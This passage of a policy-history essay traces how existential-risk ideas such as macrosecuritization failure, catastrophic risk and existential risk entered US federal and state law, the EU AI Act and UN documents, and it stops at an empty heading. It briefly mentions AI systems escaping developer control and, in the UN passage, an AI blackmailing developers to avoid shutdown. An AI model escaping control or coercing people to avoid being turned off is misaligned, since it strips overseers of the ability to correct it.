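In his doctoral thesis, defended in October 2022, Sears asked why states so rarely take extraordinary action to protect humanity. He called this "macrosecuritization failure", using Buzan and Wæver's word for securitisation on behalf of a group larger than a state.

The memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* summarises his answer as a competition between two accounts of the same danger. In one, the danger threatens humanity and calls for restraint, while in the other it threatens the nation and calls for an advantage over rivals. When the national account wins, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the danger. Sears named three things that influence which account wins: how stable the balance of power is, how strong each side's advocates are at home, and what leaders believe about the threat.

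Deogin lists ten cases from this research. Four were at least partial successes: the ozone layer, nuclear winter, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons. The other six were international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the climate emergency, biodiversity loss and AI. The pattern is therefore a tendency with several exceptions.

The count also depends on how one judges the cases. Belfield doubted that the Biological Weapons Convention was a success, because the Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. He thought Sears could have counted the agreement to limit anti-missile defences as a success instead.

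Rivalry could also cause both the national account and the failure to cooperate. If so, describing the danger differently would achieve little. Sears partly allowed for this by including the balance of power among the influences he considered, but ten cases are too few to separate the effect of language from that of rivalry.

Later work suggests other causes. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), published in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears to explain why nuclear weapons still exist. Its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, treats them as a case of the Collingridge dilemma, since people widely accepted the danger only after the weapons had become hard to eliminate. Deterrence also makes major wars rarer but far worse when they happen. Each generation gets most of the benefit and passes much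 of the risk to its successors.

Ord's arithmetic shows why this is tempting. If deterrence had a 1% chance of failing each year, the risk would be about 4% over a leader's four-year term, but 63% over a century. Solar geoengineering could pose the same problem, if a war or pandemic interrupted the spraying and temperatures soared. The summary's author thinks AI might too, if each new system were profitable and the chance of disaster from any one of them seemed small.

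### The AI race

Sears's last case, AI, has attracted the most argument. In 2024 Aschenbrenner, whose economic model Thorstad had examined, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that called superintelligence a matter of American national security and urged the United States to stay ahead of China. Deogin counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Of its seven uses of "existential", three were about a race with China and only one was clearly about the risk AI poses to everyone.

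Deogin argues that such writing helps create the race it describes. Once a government believes that national survival depends on leading in AI, pausing or sharing control looks like surrender, even if no rival is close. Aschenbrenner's defenders can answer that the rivalry is real and that one country's restraint would hand the lead to another. Both can be partly right, because a real race can speed up when each side expects the worst of the other.

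AI companies have used similar language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". The paper concludes that treating AI leadership as a matter of national security makes serious regulation very hard to defend.

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) analysed 25 American texts and found two styles of government language. Officials sometimes named adversaries and called for urgent action, and sometimes described risks to manage through regulation, as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly did. Scientific and technical organisations tended to describe AI as a danger to all humanity.

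Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite Sears but draw a more cautious conclusion than he did. They think governments should handle AI through ordinary risk management and avoid the language of emergency. Deogin suspects that treating AI as a threat to all humanity would be safer in the long run if it succeeded. Risk management can begin without agreement between Washington and Beijing, but rules made in one country do little about a dangerous system built in another.

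Even if agreement came, it could be hard to recognise. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compared policy language in three places and found similar words being used for different things. The European Union treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as part of the infrastructure of society. All three could sign the same statement about AI safety and mean different things by it.

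### Which meaning has spread further?

Ord's meaning is still used mostly by people close to existential-risk studies. The clearest recent example is the 2025 paper by Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt on AI tools for existential security. The forecasting and negotiating tools they want to speed up would help against many risks at once, which fits Ord's idea of lasting protection. They thank Ord for comments or conversations in their acknowledgements, so this use remains within a small circle.

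Sears's meaning has spread further into another discipline. In *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (*Journal of International Political Theory*, 2025), Lewis-Jones applies it to nuclear weapons and argues that the American-led international order cannot provide existential security while it relies on deterrence. Lewis-Jones also uses the phrase for a state of "high security" against threats to humanity, a meaning close to Ord's.

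Lewis-Jones disagrees with Sears about national security. Sears feared that thinking in those terms would defeat attempts to protect humanity, but Lewis-Jones expects existential security to succeed only if states come to see it as part of their national interest. This seems realistic, since a nuclear winter would destroy the states that started the war along with everyone else. It also gives officials a reason to act while still serving their own country.

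Even in international relations, scholars have borrowed Sears's explanation of failure more than the phrase "existential security". Deogin, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, and the paper on technological lock-in all use his ideas about national and humanity-wide securitisation. Those ideas extended a theory that security scholars already knew and gave them cases to dispute.

No government or international body appears to have adopted either meaning. Sears had direct access to officials as a fellow in the foresight division of Canada's foreign ministry in 2019–20, but there is no sign that the ministry took up his framework. Either version would be hard for a government to pursue, because Ord's goal is centuries away and Sears's policy would require each great power to accept limits that its rivals might evade.

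## How did catastrophic and existential risk enter national law?

The field's two basic terms, "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk", have gone further in national law than "existential security" has. In December 2022 the US Congress defined both in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which orders the Department of Homeland Security to assess both kinds of risk. This is the fourth grade of uptake, in which an institution writes an idea into a rule. But the Act binds only the federal government, and rather loosely, while newer AI laws bind companies and use much narrower terms.

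### From bill to law

Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) in the U.S. Senate on 23 June 2022. As first written, the bill required the President to set up a committee of senior officials within 90 days and, within a year, to send Congress an assessment of the risks and a strategy for meeting Americans' basic needs after a catastrophe.

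The case for the bill was mainly about coordination. Carson and Rogers (2022), both former members of Congress, noted in *Ignoring global catastrophic risk threatens American national security* that separate agencies prepare for pandemics, track asteroids and work on arms control, but that nobody had ever assessed such dangers together.

The Senate's homeland security committee approved an amended version by voice vote in August. Congress then put a further revised text into the annual defence authorisation act, which became law on 23 December. Most of the revisions weakened the bill:

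- The interagency committee disappeared. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, coordinate the work instead.
- The list of officials they must consult omits the Director of National Intelligence and the chair of the Federal Reserve, who were both in the bill.
- The President no longer has to report on whether plans for keeping the government running would survive a global catastrophe. Carson and Rogers had called these plans the country's "last line of defense".
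- The assessment no longer has to be unclassified, and the strategy no longer has to be public.
- The strategy has no deadline.

The Senate committee did add one requirement that survived, a new assessment every ten years.

### What the definitions cover

The enacted definitions are in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. They differ from those in the bill.

| Term | Bill of June 2022 | Law of December 2022 |
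|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | "the risk of human extinction" | "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" |
| Global catastrophic risk | The risk of events that could "significantly harm, set back, or destroy human civilization at the global scale" | The risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale" |
| Global catastrophic and existential threats | Threats that can cause "significant harm or destruction of human civilization at the global scale", or extinction | Threats that may cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure or significant harm to human civilization" |

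Congress adopted only the extinction half of Bostrom's definition. A permanent worldwide tyranny, which Bostrom and Ord would both call an existential catastrophe, counts under the Act only as a global catastrophic risk. The narrower meaning is easier for a government department to work with.

The third definition changed the most. It no longer mentions extinction, though the term still includes "existential", and the failure of critical infrastructure now qualifies by itself. American law defines critical infrastructure as systems vital to the United States, so a long national blackout could count as a "global catastrophic and existential threat" even if it affected no other country. This moves the term away from its scholarly meaning and closer to the department's ordinary work.

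The Act sets no minimum number of deaths for a global catastrophe. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) compares the Act's definition with the common threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, and finds that the numbers alone are not enough to identify a catastrophe. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, and heart and circulatory disease kills more than 20 million. The threshold also seems to exclude slow harms, and it leaves out damage to governments.

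### Where the wording came from

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) cites two sources for the danger of global catastrophe, neither by Bostrom or Ord. They are the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* (2021) and *Global Trends 2040*, a 2021 forecast by the National Intelligence Council, which advises American officials on long-term threats.

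Both sources have links to existential-risk studies. The Swedish foundation had co-published the 2016 report in which Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set their threshold at 10% of the population. According to Willis and colleagues, the intelligence council first described existential risk in a *Global Trends* report in 2021. Carson and Rogers quote its examples: "runaway AI, engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons, or nuclear war". All four are among the first five dangers in Bostrom's 2002 list of sudden disasters. Nanotechnology weapons are the strongest evidence of a link, because few people outside the field still ranked them with nuclear war in 2021.

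Like the foundation's report, the Act gives pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and climate change as examples, but this overlap is weaker evidence because anyone listing global disasters would probably think of these.

The committee's legislative history records no hearing on the bill, so the concept can't be traced through witnesses. Some supporters used the vocabulary loosely. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* applies "existential threats" to pandemics and climate change in general, including some that humanity would survive. The word "existential" was common in American politics by then, so its use alone is weak evidence of influence from existential-risk studies. The concept most likely reached Congress second-hand, through documents whose writers had absorbed it.

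### RAND's assessment

The department and FEMA assigned the assessment to a research centre that RAND runs for the government. The law required a report to Congress by 23 December 2023. RAND announced the assessment in its newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) on 31 October 2024, ten months after the deadline.

Willis and colleagues searched research databases for unclassified studies of six hazards and summarised what they found.

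| Hazard | How likely? | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Severe pandemic | Natural pandemics are becoming more likely | Strong for natural outbreaks, poor for laboratory accidents and engineered pathogens |
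| Climate change | Under 1% for warming of more than 4°C | Good for temperatures in the near term, less certain for later decades |
| Supervolcano | About one supereruption every 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen, unclear what they would do worldwide |
| Asteroid or comet | An object 3 km across about every 10 million years | A geological record and direct observation |

According to the assessment, global catastrophic risk has been rising and will probably keep rising over the next decade because of human activity. The risk from volcanoes and asteroids should stay level or fall. The risk from AI should increase, but the assessors could not say by how much. A commentary published by AEI, a Washington think tank, notes that the assessment does not identify climate change as an existential risk, although politicians often call it one.

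Congress asked for more numbers than RAND supplied. It wanted expert estimates of the total risk over 30 years, with likelihood and consequences stated separately. It wanted estimates for individual threats only "where reasonably feasible and credible", but set no such condition for the total. Willis and colleagues did not include the total in their list of tasks. They explain that evidence about several of the hazards is too sparse, and that even a formal survey of experts would probably not help with a danger as new as AI.

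The chance of a disaster over 30 years is easy to calculate for two of the six hazards. At RAND's rates, it is about 0.2% for a supereruption and three in a million for a 3 km asteroid. But these are the hazards that people have done least to create. A total for all six would depend almost entirely on guesses about the other four, and an official figure might have looked more exact than it was. Still, officials will have to decide how much to spend on each hazard, and their guesses are harder to examine without estimates.

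Willis and colleagues interpreted the Act's terms more broadly than Congress wrote them. They assessed deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and "reduced human capability", which includes people's health and their control over their surroundings. That last category covers a little of what Congress left out when it limited existential risk to extinction.

The assessment also considers the argument behind astronomical waste, that a utilitarian might put existential risk first because 80 trillion people could still be born. It then gives objections, including the political scientist Joseph Nye's warning against a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". Willis and colleagues looked for measures that people with different ethical views could support, such as making communities more resilient to present and future disasters, and did not choose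 a side.

The influence of existential-risk studies is easier to see in the assessment than in the Act. The assessment cites Bostrom's definition from 2002 and Ord's from 2020. Its acknowledgements thank Jason Matheny, RAND's president at the time, who had once worked at Bostrom's institute. The assessment also quotes his article on reducing the risk of human extinction.

### The other duties

The U.S. Code requires the department to follow the assessment with a strategy for protecting civilians, and to add that strategy to each of the government's operational plans for disasters. Planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, state and local governments barely function, and the armed forces are too busy to help. Few disaster plans start from such severe assumptions, so this is the part of the Act most likely to change how officials prepare.

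| Duty | Deadline | Public record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Send Congress an assessment | 23 December 2023, then every ten years | RAND's assessment, but no sign of a report from the department |
| Add the strategy to federal disaster plans | None | No sign of it |
| Test the strategy in a national exercise | One year after adding it to the plans | No sign of it |
| Report to Congress on the strategy and the exercise | One year after the exercise | No sign of it |
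| Recommend further preparations and legal powers | None | No sign of it |

The strategy has no deadline, and the time allowed for the exercise and the later report does not start until the strategy exists. The department could therefore put off the strategy indefinitely without missing any deadline.

Some of this work may have been done but not published. FEMA keeps certain annexes to its plans off public systems for security reasons, and the department could have sent Congress a report without publishing it. The duty to report was still law in April 2026, according to an online copy of the U.S. Code's *Report required* section. The next assessment, which would update the official view of AI, is not due until December 2033.

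The responsible agencies are poorly placed to do more. In August 2026 GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that FEMA had rescinded its strategic plan in 2025 and had no overall strategic direction. Inside Climate News' *FEMA Downsizing Exacerbates Longstanding Problems, Imperils Disaster Response, Federal Watchdog Says* adds that FEMA had no confirmed leader and that its parent department intended to wait for one before acting on GAO's advice.

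Homeland Security's difficulties go beyond FEMA. The OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks*, which draws on an interview with an American official, found that no office in the department assesses risk across the whole of homeland security. Officials usually study a new danger only after a senior leader worries about it. The Act was meant to correct this fragmentation, but it gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports.

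### "Catastrophic risk" in California and New York

California's 2025 AI law, SB 53, defines "catastrophic risk" on a much smaller scale, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

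The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, used the term "critical harm" and set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments brought it largely into line with California's law, including the term "catastrophic risk" and the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

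The table compares these thresholds with those that scholars have proposed, for a world of eight billion people.

| Source | Term | People killed | Multiple of California's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, and New York as amended | Catastrophic risk | More than 50, including serious injuries | 1 |
| New York as first passed | Critical harm | 100, including serious injuries | 2 |
| Bostrom and Cirkovic, as Baum read them | Global catastrophe | 10 million | 200,000 |
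| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Global catastrophe | 800 million | 16 million |
| Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis | Devastation of civilisation | 1.2 billion | 24 million |
| Atkinson | Global catastrophe | 2 billion | 40 million |
| Shulman and Thornley | Global catastrophe | 5 billion | 100 million |
| The 2022 Act | Existential risk | Everyone | 160 million |

The gap in money is smaller, since $10 trillion is 10,000 times $1 billion. A single airliner crash could pass California's threshold for deaths if AI caused it in one of the listed ways.

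A low threshold makes sense in a law that companies have to follow, because a regulator that waited for 10 million deaths would have nothing to enforce until it was too late. A low threshold also covers smaller accidents that might warn of larger ones. The closest connection with existential-risk studies is therefore in the listed causes, particularly engineered pathogens and loss of control over AI.

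The law's history supports that connection. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, had also written an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. One of that bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised a public statement in 2023 comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By then AI companies were using the term too. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy described catastrophic risks as ones that could cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California lowered the threshold and kept the companies' general approach, in which each developer writes a plan for managing such risks.

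### "Systemic risk" in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 took its main term, "systemic risk", from other fields. Financial regulators use it for the danger that one failure will spread through a whole system, as bank failures threatened to do in 2008. The EU set up a European Systemic Risk Board in 2010, and its 2022 law on digital services applied the term to very large online platforms. Willis and colleagues note that American homeland security officials also use it for failures that spread between connected systems, many of which would fall well short of a global catastrophe.

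The AI Act defines systemic risk as risk that comes from the most capable general-purpose models and can spread widely through the products built on them. The definition covers serious harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶.

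The field's concerns appear in the details of the AI Act. The preamble mentions weapons, models that copy themselves and the difficulty of keeping AI aligned with human intentions. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against existential risks, had lobbied for the law to cover general-purpose models, which the European Commission's first draft did not address. The code of practice that the Commission published in 2025 to help companies comply lists loss of control as one of four "systemic risks" they must always consider, so a term borrowed from finance now covers some of what existential risk means.

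### Definitions and duties

The 2022 bill defined extinction and called for officials to study it. The Senate committee found that the bill placed no obligations on private companies and would have no regulatory impact. California's law defines catastrophic risk to cover much smaller disasters, but it requires large AI developers to publish a plan for managing that risk, follow the plan and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, and the Commission can fine developers that don't comply.

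Even these duties may have changed less than they seem to, because the leading AI companies had published safety plans voluntarily before either set of rules applied to them. The laws matter more for a company that would rather not publish a plan, or that later wants to abandon its promises because a rival has abandoned its own.

The American Act also shows that a law can use a broad definition without imposing a strong duty. Legislators can agree that human extinction would be bad without deciding who should pay to prevent it. Imposing a duty on companies creates opponents, so its supporters need to write it in precise terms that a court can apply.

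### The House of Lords inquiry

Britain shows how the field can influence policy without a statutory definition. In December 2021 a House of Lords committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* after an inquiry into how the government assesses and plans for disasters. Martin Rees, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, sat on the committee, and researchers from the centre submitted evidence.

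The committee criticised the government for assessing most risks over only two years, which makes rare disasters look unimportant. It also recommended a new office for preparedness under a chief risk officer. The government did not create the office, but in 2022 it began to assess accidents and natural hazards over five years.

The longer period changed how officials work, although the Lords were not the only influence. The Covid-19 pandemic had exposed weaknesses in British planning, and the government had asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review its methods. Existential-risk studies probably contributed, given Rees's role, but he was also a legislator, so the field did not persuade the committee entirely from outside. Five years is still short for the dangers that concern him most. If the risk is constant, a disaster with a 1% chance of happening in a century has only about a 0.05%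 chance in five years.

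## How did existential risk enter United Nations documents?

The term "existential risks" appears in the second paragraph of the Pact for the Future, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in September 2024. The Pact does not define the term or attach any duty to it. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had used the phrase in a report three years earlier and asked for better definitions. The phrase's origins are hard to trace because diplomats were already calling dangers "existential" without meaning it in Bostrom's sense.

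### Older uses of the word

Diplomats wrote about the end of humanity long before Bostrom defined existential risk in 2002. The opening of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty refers to the devastation that a nuclear war would bring upon all mankind. Ten years later, the General Assembly's first special session on disarmament warned of an "unprecedented threat of self-extinction". Like Bostrom's definition, these texts concern humanity as a whole, but they deal with a single danger rather than a category of risks that could also include pandemics or AI.

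In 1987 Maumoon Abdul Gayoom, president of the Maldives, told the General Assembly that rising seas could mean the death of his nation. Rising seas literally threaten the existence of low-lying island states, which could lose all their land. But most of humanity would survive the loss of such a country, so neither Bostrom nor Ord would count it as an existential catastrophe.

Sometimes "existential" means little more than "extremely serious". In September 2026 Guterres named "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). He named the same three in his speech to the General Assembly six days later, according to ABC News' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026). Inequality may make other dangers worse, but it could hardly end the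 human race by itself.

One way to tell whether a text uses "existential" as scholars of existential risk do is to replace the word with "that could end the human race" and ask whether the writer would still stand by the sentence. Another is to check whether the text ranks existential risks above catastrophic ones, as those scholars do, because diplomats using the older senses of the word have no need for such a ranking.

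### *Our Common Agenda*

In *Our Common Agenda* (2021), a report requested by United Nations member states, Secretary-General António Guterres wrote that some global risks are "even existential", because in the nuclear age "humanity acquired the power to bring about its own extinction" (paragraph 97). He also named new technology, climate change and diseases that jump from animals to people as sources of "extreme, global catastrophic or even existential risks".

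Guterres's usage is close to the field's. It groups several unrelated dangers under one heading, which the disarmament texts had not done, and it includes "global catastrophic", a specialist term that few diplomats would choose by chance. However, like the US Congress the following year, Guterres used only the extinction half of Bostrom's definition.

The same report also uses looser language. Its summary describes famine, floods, fires and extreme heat as threats to "our very existence", without suggesting that they could kill everyone. The passage on small island states refers instead to the "territorial threats" of climate change.

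Guterres's case for acting drew little on the astronomical waste argument. He appealed to human dignity and to the precautionary principle in environmental law, under which governments should not wait for certainty before preventing serious harm. He also thought preparation would cost far less than failure. He wanted governments to consider future people, but the figure he gave was the 10.9 billion expected to be born this century. Bostrom's estimate for a future confined to Earth was almost a million times larger.

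In paragraph 98 Guterres called for an effort to "better define and identify" extreme, catastrophic and existential risks, but added that governments could not wait for agreed definitions before acting. He proposed two practical measures:

- The UN would give member states a Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report every five years.
- An Emergency Platform would bring together governments, UN agencies, banks, companies and experts during a global crisis. It would not be a permanent body, and any crisis of sufficient scale would trigger it automatically.

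Both were meant to work for any kind of crisis. Guterres's examples included another pandemic, a biological attack, a nuclear event and scientific developments "gone awry". Existential-risk scholars also favour plans that cover many kinds of danger, but Guterres presented the approach as a lesson of Covid-19.

Another passage resembles the vulnerable world hypothesis. Guterres wrote that new technologies were giving "far more actors" the capacity to disrupt global stability. He cited nobody for this claim, and security experts had had the same worry for decades.

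### Who supplied the wording?

An annex to *Our Common Agenda* describes how Guterres consulted people for the report. The UN Foundation organised meetings with member states. The Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, ran an online exercise that produced more than 520 proposals from participants in 147 countries. Guterres also invited papers from "thought leaders", whom the annex does not name. It names nobody from existential-risk studies, so it does not show how the phrase "existential risk" got into the report.

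The concept may have reached Guterres's report through a slightly earlier UN publication. In December 2020, eight months before the date on Guterres's report, the UN Development Programme published its 2020 *Human Development Report*, which included a short essay by Ord called "Existential risks to humanity". The technical meaning was therefore available inside the UN system, although this does not show that Guterres's drafters had read the essay.

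The links are clearer at the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction. In 2023 it published *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a study of how hazards could grow into global or existential catastrophes. The lead author, Maxime Stauffer, had co-founded the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva organisation that tries to bring concern for the long-term future into UN policy. Two of the other authors, Lara Mani and Lalitha Sundaram, worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. That year the Simon Institute also wrote a study for the office on existential risk and rapid technological change.

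Both studies contributed to a review of the Sendai Framework, the UN's voluntary agreement on reducing disasters. The idea of escalation suits a disaster agency because the agency can start from hazards that officials already monitor and examine what would make them spread. But neither study binds any government, and people close to the field wrote both, so they are weak evidence that the field persuaded UN officials.

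### Stronger words, weaker machinery

Guterres had also proposed a Summit of the Future, where governments would agree on how to handle such risks. The summit produced the Pact, which drew on his report, according to the United Nations' *About the Pact*.

An early draft of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* stated that humanity faces "a range of potentially catastrophic and existential risks". Negotiators removed "potentially", and the final text (United Nations, 2024) refers to "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". But they softened the surrounding language, replacing "a moment of acute global peril" with "a time of profound global transformation".

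The wording follows the order used in existential-risk studies, with "existential" after "catastrophic", but the paragraph doesn't explain either term. A government worried about extinction and an island state worried about rising seas could therefore both endorse it, which probably helped keep the phrase in the text during negotiations.

Successive documents described the risks in stronger terms but proposed weaker measures for dealing with them. In 2021 Guterres wanted the Emergency Platform to start automatically. In a March 2023 policy brief, he asked the Assembly for standing authority to convene it, and the first draft of the Pact, in January 2024, still provided for protocols to set up such platforms. In the adopted text, member states ask him only to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response within its existing authority.

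The brief and the Pact also use a different term, "complex global shocks", for events that severely disrupt much of the world and affect several sectors at once. Covid-19 would qualify, and so would many disasters far too small to threaten humanity's survival. The Pact's request for action from officials therefore does not depend on the concept of existential risk.

The policy brief on future generations, also from March 2023, proposed a special envoy to speak for them and a declaration of governments' commitments. The Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to the Pact. The declaration is not legally binding, but it encourages governments to plan for the long term and take account of the needs and interests of people not yet born.

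| What Guterres proposed in 2021 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Better definitions of extreme, catastrophic and existential risks | The Pact uses the last two terms without defining them |
| A global risk report every five years | The UN published a first Global Risk Report in 2025, based on a survey |
| An Emergency Platform that starts automatically | The Pact asks the Secretary-General to consider ways to improve the UN's response |
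| A Declaration on Future Generations | The Assembly adopted one in 2024 and plans to review it in 2028 |

The objections some governments raised when the Assembly adopted the Pact were not about existential risk. Russia proposed a last-minute amendment with support from Iran, North Korea, Syria and others. Global Issues' *Pact for the Future* (2024) describes the amendment as a call for non-intervention in matters of national sovereignty and for governments to take the lead over civil society and business. Russia's representative also complained that governments had not agreed on the text in advance, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. The Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider the amendment, then adopted the Pact without a vote.

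### AI and the return of "existential"

The vocabulary is easier to trace in UN statements about AI, because officials have said whose warnings they were repeating. In June 2023 Guterres told reporters that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat to humanity on a par with nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction had made the same comparison about two weeks earlier.

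Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, was just as open about his source in September 2026, when he said he shared "the concerns of industry insiders" (Euronews, *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity*, 2026). He wanted countries to agree on "red lines" and independent verification, and said he would write to AI companies asking them to reduce the risks within their control.

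Türk's meaning is close to the technical one, because he described a danger to humanity that might arise if AI systems became so powerful that their developers could no longer control them. Global Issues' *AI* (2026) reports his examples, an AI that escapes its testing environment and one that blackmails developers to avoid being turned off. By contrast, the United Nations' *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*, a summary of a 2025 Security Council debate, attributes an "existential threat to humanity" to the misuse or weaponisation of AI. The phrase could mean extinction or just a very destructive war.

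Guterres, in his 2023 remark, and Türk, in his speech, both cited AI scientists and companies as their source. Some of those people had learned to think about extinction from existential-risk studies, so the field may have influenced the UN indirectly, though neither official credited it.

### The scientific panel

The Pact did lead to one new institution that studies some of the same dangers, a scientific panel on AI. The Pact's annex on digital technology, the Global Digital Compact, provided for the panel and for a regular global dialogue among governments. The Assembly set up the 40-member panel in 2025. One of its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

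The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report in July, warning that nobody could guarantee that more capable systems would not cause "catastrophic harm". News coverage picked up the phrase, and Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026) puts it in its subheading. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026), a page from the UN's information office for Western Europe, quotes the panel as saying that AI might cause such harm "on its own or due to malicious users". The warning covers loss of control and misuse, two of the field's main concerns about AI, and a reader can accept it without deciding whether AI could cause human extinction.

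The panel assesses evidence but cannot tell governments what to do. The Assembly also limited it to non-military uses of AI, so it has no mandate to study the possible use of AI in systems that control nuclear weapons. Guterres called such use "a recipe for catastrophe" in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Of the dangers on the UN's agenda, this one has the clearest connection to the UN's older warnings about extinction.

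### The call from Bridgetown

Governments were paying far more attention to AI by then. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's main week in 2026, up from three in 2017.

On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres called on member states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks. He wanted it within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what it would include:

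- shared safety measures and common approaches to testing
- clear safeguards and basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation of advanced models
- help for countries that could not otherwise put these measures into practice

In these accounts, Guterres spoke of "risks" and "a common foundation for AI safety" but did not repeat the "existential" language he had used in September. Participants urged support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control, which addresses loss of control without mentioning extinction.

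The plainer wording may be deliberate. AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026) reports that in September President Trump had dismissed the idea that AI might destroy humanity as "a hoax". A government that rejects talk of extinction might still agree to common tests or to share reports of serious incidents. The wording would not remove the rivalry between the United States and China, which Sears would have expected to hinder agreement.

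For now the call obliges nobody to act. Member states would have to agree to begin talks, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press them.

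## Which concepts gained little traction, and why?

Bostrom's 2002 article on existential risk introduced several ideas. The term "existential risk" now appears in American law and a United Nations agreement, and some investors and research funders have adopted differential technological development. A moral rule called maxipok and the sorting of disasters into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers have far fewer known users outside the field. All four ideas had the same author, journal and publication date, so differences between the ideas themselves probably explain why some spread further than others.

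Three later ideas also seem to have stayed mostly inside the field: the singleton, the long reflection and the lesser categories of information hazard.

### Measuring the difference

Cremer and Kemp's 2021 paper *Democratising Risk* compares Google Scholar citation counts from 10 May 2021. Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 articles on existential risk had 1,046 citations combined, while a 2018 paper by Liu and colleagues, which proposes a different way to analyse such risks, had 24. Part of the gap is due to age, because Bostrom's articles had been out for 19 and 8 years and the Liu paper for only three. Bostrom's articles averaged about 39 citations per article per year and the Liu paper 8, which reduces the ratio from 44 to one to about five to one.

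Citation counts don't show which of an article's ideas people are citing. Someone who cites the 2002 article may be using its definition, borrowing its advice on technology or attacking its ethics. Sorting the citing papers by discipline would help, but the labels can mislead. For example, Thorstad's papers count as philosophy, although he wrote one of them at an institute next to Bostrom's.

Searching for a concept by name works well for "maxipok", which has no other meaning, but badly for "crunch" or for "singleton", which mathematicians use for a set with one member. It also misses any concept that someone has renamed.

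Official documents are a better guide to practical influence. The 2022 American Act and the Pact for the Future mention existential risk, and the July 2026 policy on pathogen research mentions information hazards. None of the three contains "maxipok", "singleton" or "long reflection". But these documents are a biased sample, because they attract attention for containing the successful terms. A fair comparison would require searching a large collection of policy documents for every term.

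A low count can also hide quite different outcomes:

- **Ignored:** Lewis and colleagues adopted Bostrom's definition of an information hazard in 2018 but used none of his six modes.
- **Known but rejected:** Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quoted several proposals for a long reflection and called the idea "spectacularly bad".
- **Adopted under another name:** Sandbrink and colleagues published differential technological development as "risk-sensitive innovation".
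- **Kept as a word without its argument:** Rendall and colleagues used the phrase "unilateralist's curse" without the model behind it.

### Maxipok

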